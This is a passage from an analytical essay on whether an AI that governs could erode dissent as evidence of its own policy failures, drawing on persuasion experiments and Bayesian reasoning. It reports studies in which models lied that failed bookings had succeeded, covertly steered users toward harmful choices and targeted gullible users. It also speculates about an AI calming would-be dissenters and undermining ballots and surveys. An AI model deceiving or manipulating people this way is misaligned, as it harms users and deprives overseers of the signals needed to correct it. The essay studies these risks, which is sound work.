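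Chatbots also compare well with human persuaders, at least in some formats. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which conversations with chatbots shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for videos of human advocates. The videos lasted a minute at most and viewers could not get their objections answered, so human advocates might have done better in conversation.

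Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, people who talked to a model about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who talked to a model about a non-political topic. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, and the effect on signing among those who already did.

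An AI might therefore affect dissent without changing private opinion, by talking discontented people into or out of protesting. These experiments tested only encouragement, and signing a petition in Britain is easy and carries little risk, so they are weak evidence about people deciding whether to oppose a government that might punish them.

### Would people notice?

If a governing AI argued openly for its policies, people would know that it was trying to persuade them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI hides its purpose. They had 233 people discuss made-up problems, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict, with an AI assistant. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Some assistants tried to help, some secretly aimed to steer the person towards a harmful option,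 and some had both that secret aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: found the assistant helpful | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| Financial problems: switched to a harmful option | 28% or 36% | 61% or 62% | 60% |
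| Financial problems: found the assistant helpful | 98% | 87% | 79% |
| Financial problems: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13% | 29% |

(Sabour and colleagues give two figures in two of the cells.)

When the problem was emotional, people rated an assistant that was working against them almost exactly as highly as one that was trying to help. They were more suspicious when the problem was about money, especially if the assistant used tactics, but most still found it helpful. Nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected an ulterior motive, so more may have had doubts than mentioned any. Participants also had nothing at stake, and people are probably more careful with their own savings than with an imaginary person's.

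The result still gives reason to doubt that citizens would detect a governing AI's influence from how it felt to use. A user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant has served her well, which is also a reason to be wary of systems trained on users' approval.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. People who use a chatbot for recipes and travel plans may never give it a chance to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to find out how much this matters. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment began.

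They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

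The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error from zero to about 0.07. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but on average basic income arose in only two or three conversations over the whole period, and 40% of the group never met it. This can't be the full explanation, though. If the people who never met the argument were unaffected, the average effect on the others was

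0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

or about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A few remarks in passing are evidently much weaker than a sustained argument.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstated the danger to democracies. A company that wanted to change many minds would have to argue openly, and users could then object, leave or demand regulation. Their study is the best evidence so far about persuasion in ordinary use, and it should lower estimates of how much a commercial chatbot could covertly change people's views.

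The study is less reassuring about an AI that controls more than the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, without forcing anyone to discuss anything. Within three weeks the share had risen to 60%, which would have taken 11 weeks longer at the previous pace. A governing AI that set the school timetable and selected the news could create far more openings for its arguments, and its users might have no other service to switch to.

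### Influence that nobody intended

An AI can also pass on a political slant without being told to persuade, because governments have written or censored some of the text it learned from. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in six studies, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026).

The researchers took newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and material from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, then searched for the same wording in a large public collection of training text. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the official material, which was about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents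 came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had already spread to other parts of the web.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving a small open model extra training on it. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it answered that China was a democratic country. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

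The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared answers from one model, GPT-3.5, without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the two about equally. Across 37 countries whose languages are largely spoken only there, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to governments that tightly control the media.

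None of these studies is decisive on its own, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models. But the experiment with the small model shows that the mechanism can work, and the commercial models behave as one would expect if it does. The researchers also repeated several tests on newer models and got similar results. Molly Roberts, one of the researchers, stresses in Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies meant to please these governments or that the governments had chatbots in mind.

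That lack of intent makes the findings especially relevant to a well-meaning AI. Suppose people in some country have hidden their objections to a policy for 20 years, and an AI learns about the policy from what they wrote. It will find plenty of praise and few objections. Unless text from other countries fills the gap, a student who asks about the policy will get an honest summary of a misleading record, from an AI that appears neutral, because her grandparents kept their objections to themselves.

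### Scarce attention and rival persuaders

In their interview with Truex, Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts gave several reasons to doubt that AI persuasion will have large effects outside experiments. Pan thinks attention is the main constraint. AI makes political messages almost free to produce, but people have no more time than before to read them. During an election, every party will also use the same tools, so a voter may hear an excellent argument from each side and keep roughly the same views.

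People may also learn to discount what they read. Pan has noticed that social media users often respond to a post by asking whether AI made it. Truex's unpublished research found something similar in China, where readers of the *People's Daily* seemed to know that it favoured the government and adjusted for this. Pan cited an economic model of media under political influence in which fully rational readers end up learning less because they can't tell which reports to trust. On that account, AI would be more likely to leave people confused or indifferent than to convert them. Dissent could still fail to reveal mistakes, since people who believe nothing they hear may also doubt accurate reports of a failing policy.

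Roberts said that research on targeting messages at particular people had not found large effects so far, which agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. She added that targeting might still matter for a few important people even if it did little on average. In Kuran's ten-person society, for example, persuading one woman could have prevented the cascade while barely changing average opinion.

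The eight-week experiment strongly supports Pan's argument about attention. Her argument about rivals depends on rivals existing, and she and Roberts both see how that could change. Roberts compared the present to the period before cable television, when a few channels supplied most people's information and critics complained that governments could easily co-opt them. A handful of AI models now play a similar role. China can block foreign models and regulate its own, and most people there will use what is available. Pan agreed that if people rely on a few models both to write about the world and to learn about it, whoever controls those models will have "a lot of sway".

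Pan also pointed out that Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download and modify. This makes it harder for a government to control every model, if people have the skill and the computers to run their own. Competition between companies could have the same effect. Concentration is therefore possible but not yet established.

A governing AI could be the extreme case. If one system wrote the textbooks, selected the news and answered most people's questions, no rival would counter its arguments, and it would not have to compete for attention in the same way. People would also find it hard to correct for its bias. Readers of the *People's Daily* can correct for the paper's bias because they have heard other accounts and know whose newspaper it is, but someone who had learned everything from one source would have nothing to compare it with. These effects would follow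 only if the AI controlled information as well as government. An AI that ran hospitals and housing would be much less able to change what people think if they read independent newspapers and used other companies' models.

### What would years of exposure do?

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose an AI shifts opinion by an amount d in each eight-week period, and that a fraction r of the earlier shift survives to the end of the next period. The total eventually approaches

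d ÷ (1 − r)

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot give people a favourable view of social media. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. If the shift kept fading at that rate, about 26% would remain after eight weeks. With a new shift of d = 0.034 every eight weeks, the total would then level off at about 0.046 standard deviations, hardly more than the effect of the first eight weeks. If 90% remained after each eight weeks, the total would level off at 0.34, about as much as one open conversation achieved. If nothing faded, it would pass 2 standard deviations within ten years, enough to transform a society's opinions.

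The weekly surveys in the experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, which counts against the last possibility. But the participants spent most of their time away from the chatbot, among friends and news sources it had not influenced, which may be why opinions drift back. In a society where friends and newspapers had all taken their views from the same AI, little might pull anyone back, and r could be much higher than any experiment has measured.

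The participants were also adults who already had opinions and could put their objections into words, so researchers could measure persuasion by comparing their views before and after. A child who had talked to a governing AI since the age of three would have no earlier political opinion for it to change. The AI could instead influence which questions she learned to ask and what she thought it was reasonable to expect from a government. None of the chatbot experiments measured this kind of influence.

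The East German and Chinese cases come closer, since one covers decades and the other three years of adolescence. Both suggest that a state can durably change some political attitudes without making people generally content. But a governing AI could answer each child's doubts in private at any hour, which East German teachers could not do. East German children also went home to parents who remembered a different system. The first generation to grow up under a governing AI would have such parents too, but their grandchildren might not, and by then there might be nobody outside the system to compare them with.

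## What happens to the signal when one system both reads and shapes opinion?

If one AI could both read and shape opinion, dissent might stop correcting its mistakes in two ways. People could stay unhappy without ever showing it together, or they could stop being unhappy while the mistake remained. Both possibilities are inferred by combining Kuran's model of hidden opposition, which was not about AI, with research on machine learning systems scored on people's approval, which was not about governments. Nobody has tested this connection.

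### Dissent that never surfaces

An AI could keep dissent hidden by calming a single person. In Kuran's example of a ten-person society, a humiliation lowers one woman's threshold for joining the open opposition from 20% to 10%, which sets off a cascade. If a prompt apology, a better job or a soothing conversation raised her threshold back to 20%, open opposition would stay at 10%. This use of the example goes beyond what Kuran wrote.

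The AI has then raised the average threshold only from 46% to 47%, without changing the other nine people's views.

The AI has to calm her before she speaks out. Once she has, open opposition is 20%, which is enough for the third person to join, and calming her no longer stops the others. So the AI needs to read her mood early or know beforehand whose anger would matter most.

The society stays as explosive as it was. A rise of 0.1 in open opposition would start the cascade, which would end 0.8 above the present level, so by Kuran's measure the revolutionary potential is

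0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

both before the insult and after the apology. Yet the country could look quite free. The one open dissenter can go on making speeches, since he is harmless as long as he is alone. Before 1789 the French police tolerated street riots if the rioters limited their violence and stayed out of certain quarters, as Kuran describes, and people mistook the monarchy's ability to keep order within these rules for security.

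Ten people make the AI's task look too easy, however. In a country of ten million, each of them would stand for a million, so the AI might have to calm a great many people at once. Other officials would also go on insulting other people. Suppose that one incident a week could start a cascade and that the AI independently catches 99% of them. The chance that none gets through is

over one year: 0.99⁵² ≈ 59%

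over ten years: 0.99⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If the AI catches 99.99% of incidents, its chance of catching every one is about 95% over ten years and 59% over a century. The rate of one incident a week is invented, but the calculation suggests that an AI would have to be extraordinarily reliable to keep widespread dissent hidden permanently, and that a less reliable one would only postpone the cascade.

Meanwhile the eight people who would have taken part in the cascade stay silent, and only the AI can use the evidence of error.

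### Discontent that disappears

An AI could avoid this constant watching by changing what the eight silent people think. Suppose they all privately oppose a failing policy, and the AI persuades them it is fine. The table compares three countries with the same proportions as the ten-person society.

| | Policy works, people are content | Policy fails, dissent stays hidden | Policy fails, AI has removed the discontent |
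|---|---|---|---|
| Privately oppose the policy | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Openly oppose it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gap that a perfect list experiment would find | 0 points | 80 points | 0 points |
| Revolutionary potential | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Every row is the same for the country where the policy works and the country where the AI has removed the discontent, because every row measures opposition, and the policy can fail without anyone opposing it.

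People could still discover the failure in other ways, such as counting illnesses or comparing the country with another. But measurements help only if somebody thought to make them, and an old survey would not show whether the AI had fixed the policy or persuaded people to accept it.

When the AI shapes private opinion, it loses the evidence of dissent too. Even if it reads everyone's private opinion perfectly, it finds that nearly everyone is satisfied, and it can sincerely report that the policy has succeeded. If people had only hidden their dissent, the AI would still have detected it.

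This is more likely when the same AI can both read and shape opinion. It can see which message left people happier, use that message again and then measure the improvement it has produced. An AI that could only read opinion would keep finding the residents' unhappiness, while one that could only shape opinion would have to guess which arguments worked, and its clumsier attempts might provoke complaints.

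### What does calm prove?

The loss of evidence is easiest to see by counting. Imagine 1,000 countries, of which 100 are making a serious error. Suppose that 30% of the failing countries are calm and 90% of the sound ones are. These figures are invented. That gives 30 calm countries that are failing and 810 that are sound, so the chance that a calm country is failing is

30 ÷ (30 + 810) ≈ 3.6%

Observing calm lowers the estimated chance of serious error from 10% to 3.6%. Observing unrest raises it to about 44%, because 70 of the 160 restless countries are failing. A government facing unrest would have good reason to investigate.

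Now suppose that an AI shapes opinion so well that failing countries are calm 90% of the time too:

90 ÷ (90 + 810) = 10%

Among calm countries, 10% are failing, the same share the calculation started with, so calm is not evidence of whether a country is failing. Unrest isn't either, because 10 of the 100 restless countries are failing, which is also 10%.

Observers who didn't know about the shaping would still take calm as good news. They would put the chance of serious error at 3.6% when it was really 10%. If each decade of calm were independent evidence, a second one would lower their estimate to 1.2%, while the true figure stayed at 10%. The decades aren't independent, because people who kept quiet in one will probably keep quiet in the next, so the estimate should fall more slowly, but any fall would still be unjustified.

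Calm is weaker evidence of good government if people even suspect that the AI shapes opinion. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI shapes opinion this well should expect 60% of failing countries to be calm, halfway between 30% and 90%. The chance of error in a calm country is then 60 out of 870, or 6.9%. An AI that had left opinion alone would therefore get less credit than it deserved for its contented citizens, unless those citizens could check that it had.

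The same thing can happen to other evidence that governments rely on. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) treats government as a loop in which institutions receive demands from the public, process them and report back. Officials who ask the public to comment on a proposed rule have usually taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. If AI helps everybody write such letters, a good letter is no longer a sign of either, even if a real person sent it and meant it. The officials may then misread what the public wants, even if every AI system involved has behaved properly.

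### Systems that change their own score

A governing AI could lose the signal this way without intending to deceive anyone. Residents' approval of their housing depends on both the quality of the flats and the residents' expectations. If the AI's score is based on approval, either better flats or lower expectations will raise it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied an early, simple version of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They simulated a news service and scored its recommendation system on how accurately it predicted readers' clicks. The system could improve its score by learning what readers liked or by making them easier to predict. In the simulation, seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers visited less often if they were shown articles they didn't like.

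The researchers then compared ordinary training with a method that trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Both methods used accuracy as the score. The competing recommenders became accurate sooner, but their readers' interests also changed faster and further, and their audience narrowed faster.

The competition kept whichever recommenders scored well, including those that had made their readers more predictable without any plan to do so. The extra change in readers appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their readers less under competition than under ordinary training, so a test on weak systems would have missed the problem. The simulation shows that a change in training method can bring out this behaviour while the score stays the same. It can't show how often this happens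 in real news services, because the researchers built it so that articles changed people's tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when changing people pays. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. If Bob rates each step according to how he feels at that moment, the first conspiracy theory earns −100 and each later one earns 100. After three steps the total is

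−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

and from then on, the best policy for the system is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than the system could ever make them without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change them. A governing AI might plan over decades, in which case a few years of unpopular persuasion would cost it little by comparison. That application is an inference from the theorem.

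Scoring the system by what Bob wanted at the start would protect him from conversion. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either rewarded some influence that people might object to or made the system so cautious that it often did nothing.

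That work shows what would earn the highest score, but a real system might never find it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would find it through training. The researchers took a small model already trained to be safe and rewarded it when simulated users gave it a thumbs-up. In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight or something similar, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted this. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

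The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. This is the closest experimental parallel to an AI that deals with discontent by getting people to want less, because a user who has decided to stay at home has no reason to complain about the booking system.

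In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful impulses, such as a wish to take drugs, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model. If a governing AI learned to calm only the few people who might start a cascade, a test of how it treated the average citizen could also miss this.

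Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained in this way to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, so it can't prove that the model meant to help or to manipulate the user. The result still suggests that people should give little weight to an AI's assurance that it changed their minds for their benefit.

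Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but some evidence comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

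However, among the conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got more approval than average. Some people who sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it and felt that the words were not theirs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program companies use in training assistants to predict which answers people will like. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. The people who choose to rate conversations may be unusual, and some may want an assistant to decide for them. But the finding fits the earlier experiment, in which people were often pleased with assistants that steered them towards harm.

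These results support the idea that a system can raise its score by influencing the people who give it, but they are weaker evidence that a governing AI would make dissent disappear. In Williams's experiments, the model also learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme they were. An assistant trained to please would probably tell a critic of the government that she was right, which could strengthen her opposition. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include the hardening of people's existing views among the dangers of AI for this reason. A governing AI would have an incentive to remove dissent only if its score depended on how people feel about the government or its policies.

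Researchers are now trying to measure the methods AI uses to influence people separately from their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India that record both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Both measures are useful because the news recommenders in Krueger's simulation changed their readers without using any trick an observer could have identified.

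### Some people would not be persuaded

The shaping of opinion would surely be incomplete. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion found only a tiny effect, and people sometimes notice when an AI is trying to influence them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who recognised flattery and blamed it on how companies train their models or on a wish to keep customers. Some of them stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Others were less able to leave, and one wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

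If a fifth of the population kept objecting to a failing policy, researchers could still ask those people what was wrong. The signal would be weaker, but it would exist. The objection is right to this extent, and it counts against any claim that a governing AI would inevitably wipe out dissent.

An AI can escape correction without persuading everyone. In the first society in Kuran's 1989 paper, a fifth of the people privately lean towards the opposition, but no rise in the opposition's expected support can start a revolution. The dissenters could publish their views and fill a square, but most of their neighbours would still sincerely disagree with them. If an AI moved opinion this far, some evidence of its mistake would remain, but nobody would have the power to make it act on that evidence.

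### Pain and loss

People who are hungry, ill or grieving know it, and talking to them doesn't remove the cause. This is the best reason to think that dissent would survive the gravest failures. The widows near Calcutta who reported so little illness suggest that people can get used to suffering, but few starving people are unaware that they are hungry.

A well-meaning AI would probably notice hunger and illness without help from dissenters, because it would already be measuring them. The errors it failed to measure would more often involve the loss of things like independence, company or a familiar way of life. These are also the losses people can most easily learn to live with, or never notice if they were born too late to have had what was lost.

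The 1,000 countries show what follows. Suppose that half of the 100 failing ones are hurting people in ways that persuasion can't hide, so that 30% of these are calm, as before. The other half are failing in ways that people can learn to accept, and 90% of those are calm:

painful failures that are calm: 0.30 × 50 = 15

accepted failures that are calm: 0.90 × 50 = 45

Of 870 calm countries, 60 would be failing, which is still a lower rate than average. But three quarters of those failures would be ones that people had learned to accept. The objection holds for famine and plague, but it is much weaker for the mistakes that a capable and kindly government would be most likely to make.

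### An AI that wants to be corrected

It is reasonable to hope that a properly aligned AI, meaning one whose aims match those of the people it serves, would value dissent as evidence and choose to listen. If an AI understood that its values might be wrong, it would have good reason to protect dissent, which is what would most likely reveal the errors.

However, wanting to listen is not enough if the AI is too sure of itself. In the original example, before any shaping, unrest was seven times as likely in a failing country as in a sound one. An AI that began with a 10% chance that it was seriously wrong would conclude from unrest that the chance was 44%. One that began with a chance of 0.1% would hear exactly the same complaints, weigh them correctly and conclude

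0.001 × 0.7 ÷ (0.001 × 0.7 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.7%

The AI would be more than 99% sure that the people were mistaken. Explaining the policy to them until they felt better would then seem kind, and it could do so without ignoring anyone.

An AI that sincerely wanted to serve people would also have to decide which of their opinions to serve, and its good intentions would not settle the choice. A resident may object to her flat this year and, after a year of friendly conversation, be glad that nobody acted on her complaint. The same problem arises with Bob, because his earlier and later selves disagree about whether the system treated him well.

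So the objection succeeds for an AI that keeps serious doubts about its own values and acts on them. Its citizens would still need a way to tell it apart from a merely confident AI, because both might sound equally attentive and govern a calm country.

### Correcting mistakes before anyone complains

An AI that read opinion well might not need dissent, since it could rehouse the lonely families before any of them protested. People would then be calm because their problems had been solved. This would be a large improvement, since governments have often ignored such problems until crowds forced them to act.

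Current training methods are poorly suited to this kind of reading. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that developers usually average many people's judgments and treat disagreement as noise. A policy that suited 60% of people and made the rest miserable could score well on such an average. Gârbacea argues that models should learn what each person prefers, and that the dangers, including manipulation, are manageable within fixed safety limits. Knowing each family individually would help a governing AI find the unhappy ones, but it would also help the AI find the argument most likely to reconcile each of them to staying where they were.

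Outsiders would have trouble telling which it had done, because nobody would see a complaint or a correction and the families would be content in either case. If the AI acted on its predictions early enough, people might never talk to one another about what was bothering them. In Leipzig, many people worked out what they wanted through such talk.

Even so, the objection is hard to answer, because the AI might make so few lasting mistakes that losing the outside check was worth it. Suppose it corrects 80 of the 100 serious errors in the 1,000 countries. Only 2% of countries are then failing, which is better than the 3.6% that calm used to indicate, even if calm no longer proves anything. The remaining 20 errors are the ones the AI doesn't recognise, and nobody else can correct them either. If an ordinary government's error lasts 20 years on average, the two cases compare as follows:

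ordinary governments: 100 errors × 20 years = 2,000 years of error

governing AI: 20 errors × 100 years = 2,000 years of error

The AI does better if its remaining errors last less than a century on average and worse if they last longer. Other numbers would move the break-even point, but having fewer errors would still mean risking that some never end. The objection therefore stands unless there is reason to think that the AI's uncorrected errors would be very long-lived or very severe. An AI that governed without interruption and taught each new generation might well produce long-lived errors.

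### No government leaves opinion alone

Every government shapes opinion through its schools, its laws and the example it sets, and its opponents shape opinion too. Kuran counts changing people's private preferences among the main tasks of a revolutionary leader, and says that Khomeini managed to be "all things to all people": a deliverer of dignity to the downtrodden, a redistributor to the poor and a democrat to the Marxists. If no opinion is free from influence, it is hard to say what a governing AI's influence would spoil.

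Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. This baseline is workable for an app that recommends videos, but much less useful for an AI that runs the schools, because closing them would also change what children think. Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers that describe Bob's conversion would also describe a reluctant child whom a teacher has taught to love reading. The objection that no neutral baseline exists is therefore correct, and a governing AI could not follow a rule that forbade it to affect opinion.

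The case for preserving dissent doesn't depend on neutrality, though. Calm was informative in the 1,000 countries because it was three times as common where policies worked as where they failed. Influence does harm when it reduces that difference, and some influence increases it. Suppose that schools taught children to question officials and complain about bad services, so that only 10% of failing countries and 60% of sound ones were calm. The chance that a calm country was failing would be

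10 ÷ (10 + 540) ≈ 1.8%

or half the original 3.6%. The schools would have shaped everyone's opinions and made them better evidence. A governing AI could do the same if it taught people how to find fault with it.

Public opinion can signal that a policy is failing only if people would think differently when it fails. To test this, someone has to check whether people resented failures that are already known. Where there are many governments and independent researchers, they can discover one another's failures. If a single AI governed everywhere and collected all the statistics, the only known failures would be the ones it had recognised itself.

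## What could keep dissent informative under a governing AI?

People could catch failures that a governing AI didn't recognise if they had ways to find and announce them that the AI didn't control. The most familiar is the secret ballot, which helps people say what they believe.

Poland's election of 4 June 1989 revealed the extent of dissent to rulers and citizens at the same time, without a riot. The communist leaders had reserved most seats in the lower house for the party and its allies, and 35 well-known figures stood unopposed on a national list. Voters could cross out names, and only two of the 35 were elected. According to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of the Central Committee Secretariat Meeting*, the opposition movement Solidarity ultimately won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. CHNM's *Minutes No. 64 from an Expanded Meeting of the PZPR CC Secretariat* quotes the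 prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, as saying the next day, "We had a false assessment of the situation." The interior minister reported that the result had shocked the opposition too.

### Keeping a ballot secret

A ballot works this way only if voters are sure that nobody can trace their votes. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, studied Chile, where landlords controlled many farm workers' votes until an effective secret ballot arrived in 1958. In their explanation, workers on large estates earned more than they could elsewhere, so a landlord could threaten to dismiss anyone who voted for the wrong party. Before the reform, right-wing parties did much better in places with more of these workers, but afterwards the difference disappeared. Citizens who depended on a governing AI for their flats, jobs and medical care would have even more to fear from a traceable vote.

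Some ballots have been secret only in name. In nineteenth-century Germany, parties often printed their own ballots, and a poor man might be able to get only the squire's. In France, ballots differed slightly in thickness, colour or size until 1913, so officials could work out how people had voted. A governing AI might guess someone's vote from her shopping and her friends. Even if the votes were counted correctly, this could frighten her into changing hers. Paper ballots, booths without cameras and a public count by people would protect her better than the AI's promise not to look.

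An AI that ran the ballot could defeat its purpose without cheating. If it slightly overvalued short commutes, it might ask residents whether they wanted quicker journeys but never whether they wanted their old neighbours back. If it lost, it might decide that people had misunderstood, explain the policy again and hold another vote. Poland's authorities changed their election rules between rounds. IPN's *The elections of 4 June 1989* describes a decree of 12 June that moved 33 lost seats from the national list to ordinary constituencies, where voters could fill them in the second round. Solidarity consented, but a ruler without organised opponents would not need anyone's consent. Citizens would therefore need the power to put their own questions on the ballot and make the result binding.

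Even a perfect ballot can't make people's beliefs reflect their conditions. If an AI has persuaded residents that flats that leave them lonely are fine, they will vote for those flats even when the ballot is completely secret.

### Places the AI may not read

People also need to be able to talk privately before they vote. If the AI were not allowed to monitor homes, letters and telephones, people could speak frankly to one another, as some East Germans did in churches. Private conversation mainly protects the link from belief to speech. It also helps people connect their beliefs to the conditions they live in, since a tenant who talks to her neighbours about damp may discover what is causing it.

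Privacy alone may not keep dissent informative. If the AI wrote people's schoolbooks and chose their news, they may repeat its arguments even in private. A slightly mistaken AI that controlled which conversations stayed private could also make well-meant exceptions, first to prevent a murder, then a suicide, then ordinary unhappiness. The protection would be stronger if the AI had no connection to private rooms or the telephone network, because citizens could check that more easily than they could check that a connected AI was not listening.

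### Surveys with a fixed point

An independent survey body can find dissent between elections. If it published its results, citizens would also learn how many others shared their complaints. It would need its own money, interviewers and address list. If the AI supplied the addresses, it could leave out a district without anyone noticing, perhaps because it thought the residents were too distressed to be interviewed.

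Ordinary questions would not reveal a decline in what people expect, but a survey could measure it by asking people to judge something that never changes. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports a study that used this method with human judges rating AI-generated research ideas. The second batch scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the rating of a human-written idea shown both times rose by 0.44 points. The judges had become more generous, and the AI's apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

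A survey body could describe an imaginary family living in a particular flat, far from its relatives, and ask people every year to rate how satisfactory that living situation was. If ratings rose from 3 to 7 out of 10 while the description stayed the same, people's standards would have changed. The survey could not show whether they had learned something or merely given up hope, but somebody would know to investigate. An AI running the survey might drop the old description as out of date, and the survey would then lose its fixed basis for comparison.

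In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) points to "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens deliberate and developers use their conclusions to help train AI systems. Deliberation could strengthen both links, because people hear about one another's troubles before they answer, but it would strengthen neither if the AI wrote the briefing papers and decided which conclusions to learn from.

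### Communities outside the AI's influence

Comparison communities aim directly at the link from conditions to belief. If some people never heard the AI's arguments, researchers could see how they judged its policies. It would not be enough to find a remote village and ask whether its people were happier, because they would differ from everyone else in both what they heard and how they lived. Researchers would need to separate the two, as in this invented example:

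| Share of residents who are content | Schools and news from the AI | Independent schools and news |
|---|---|---|
| New flats | 90% | 50% |
| Old flats | 85% | 70% |

Among people with independent news, the new flats reduce contentment from 70% to 50%. Among people in the new flats, the AI's influence raises it from 50% to 90%, which hides the damage. Someone who compared the AI's society (new flats, the AI's news) with a fully separate village (old flats, independent news) would find 90% against 70% and praise the policy. Death rates and other evidence that doesn't depend on attitudes can supplement comparisons of contentment.

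People who choose to live apart from an AI probably differ from those who don't, so researchers would do better to assign districts at random or introduce policies in different years, as China did with its textbooks. Even then, the groups being compared would influence each other through news and relatives.

The communities might also gradually disappear. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who keep up abilities that don't depend on AI. They have slightly fewer children than others while AI works, but only they have children in a generation when it fails. If failures are rare enough, too little independence may survive for people to control AI. If a tenth of the population is independent and independence reduces offspring by 5% per generation, the independent share falls to about 4% after 20 generations without a failure. In practice, more people might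 leave because the AI's hospitals were better.

A kind AI would find it hard to leave these communities alone, because it would see people going without its medicine and hearing things it believed were wrong. If the AI were in charge of the comparison, it would have a humane reason to end it.

### Several AIs

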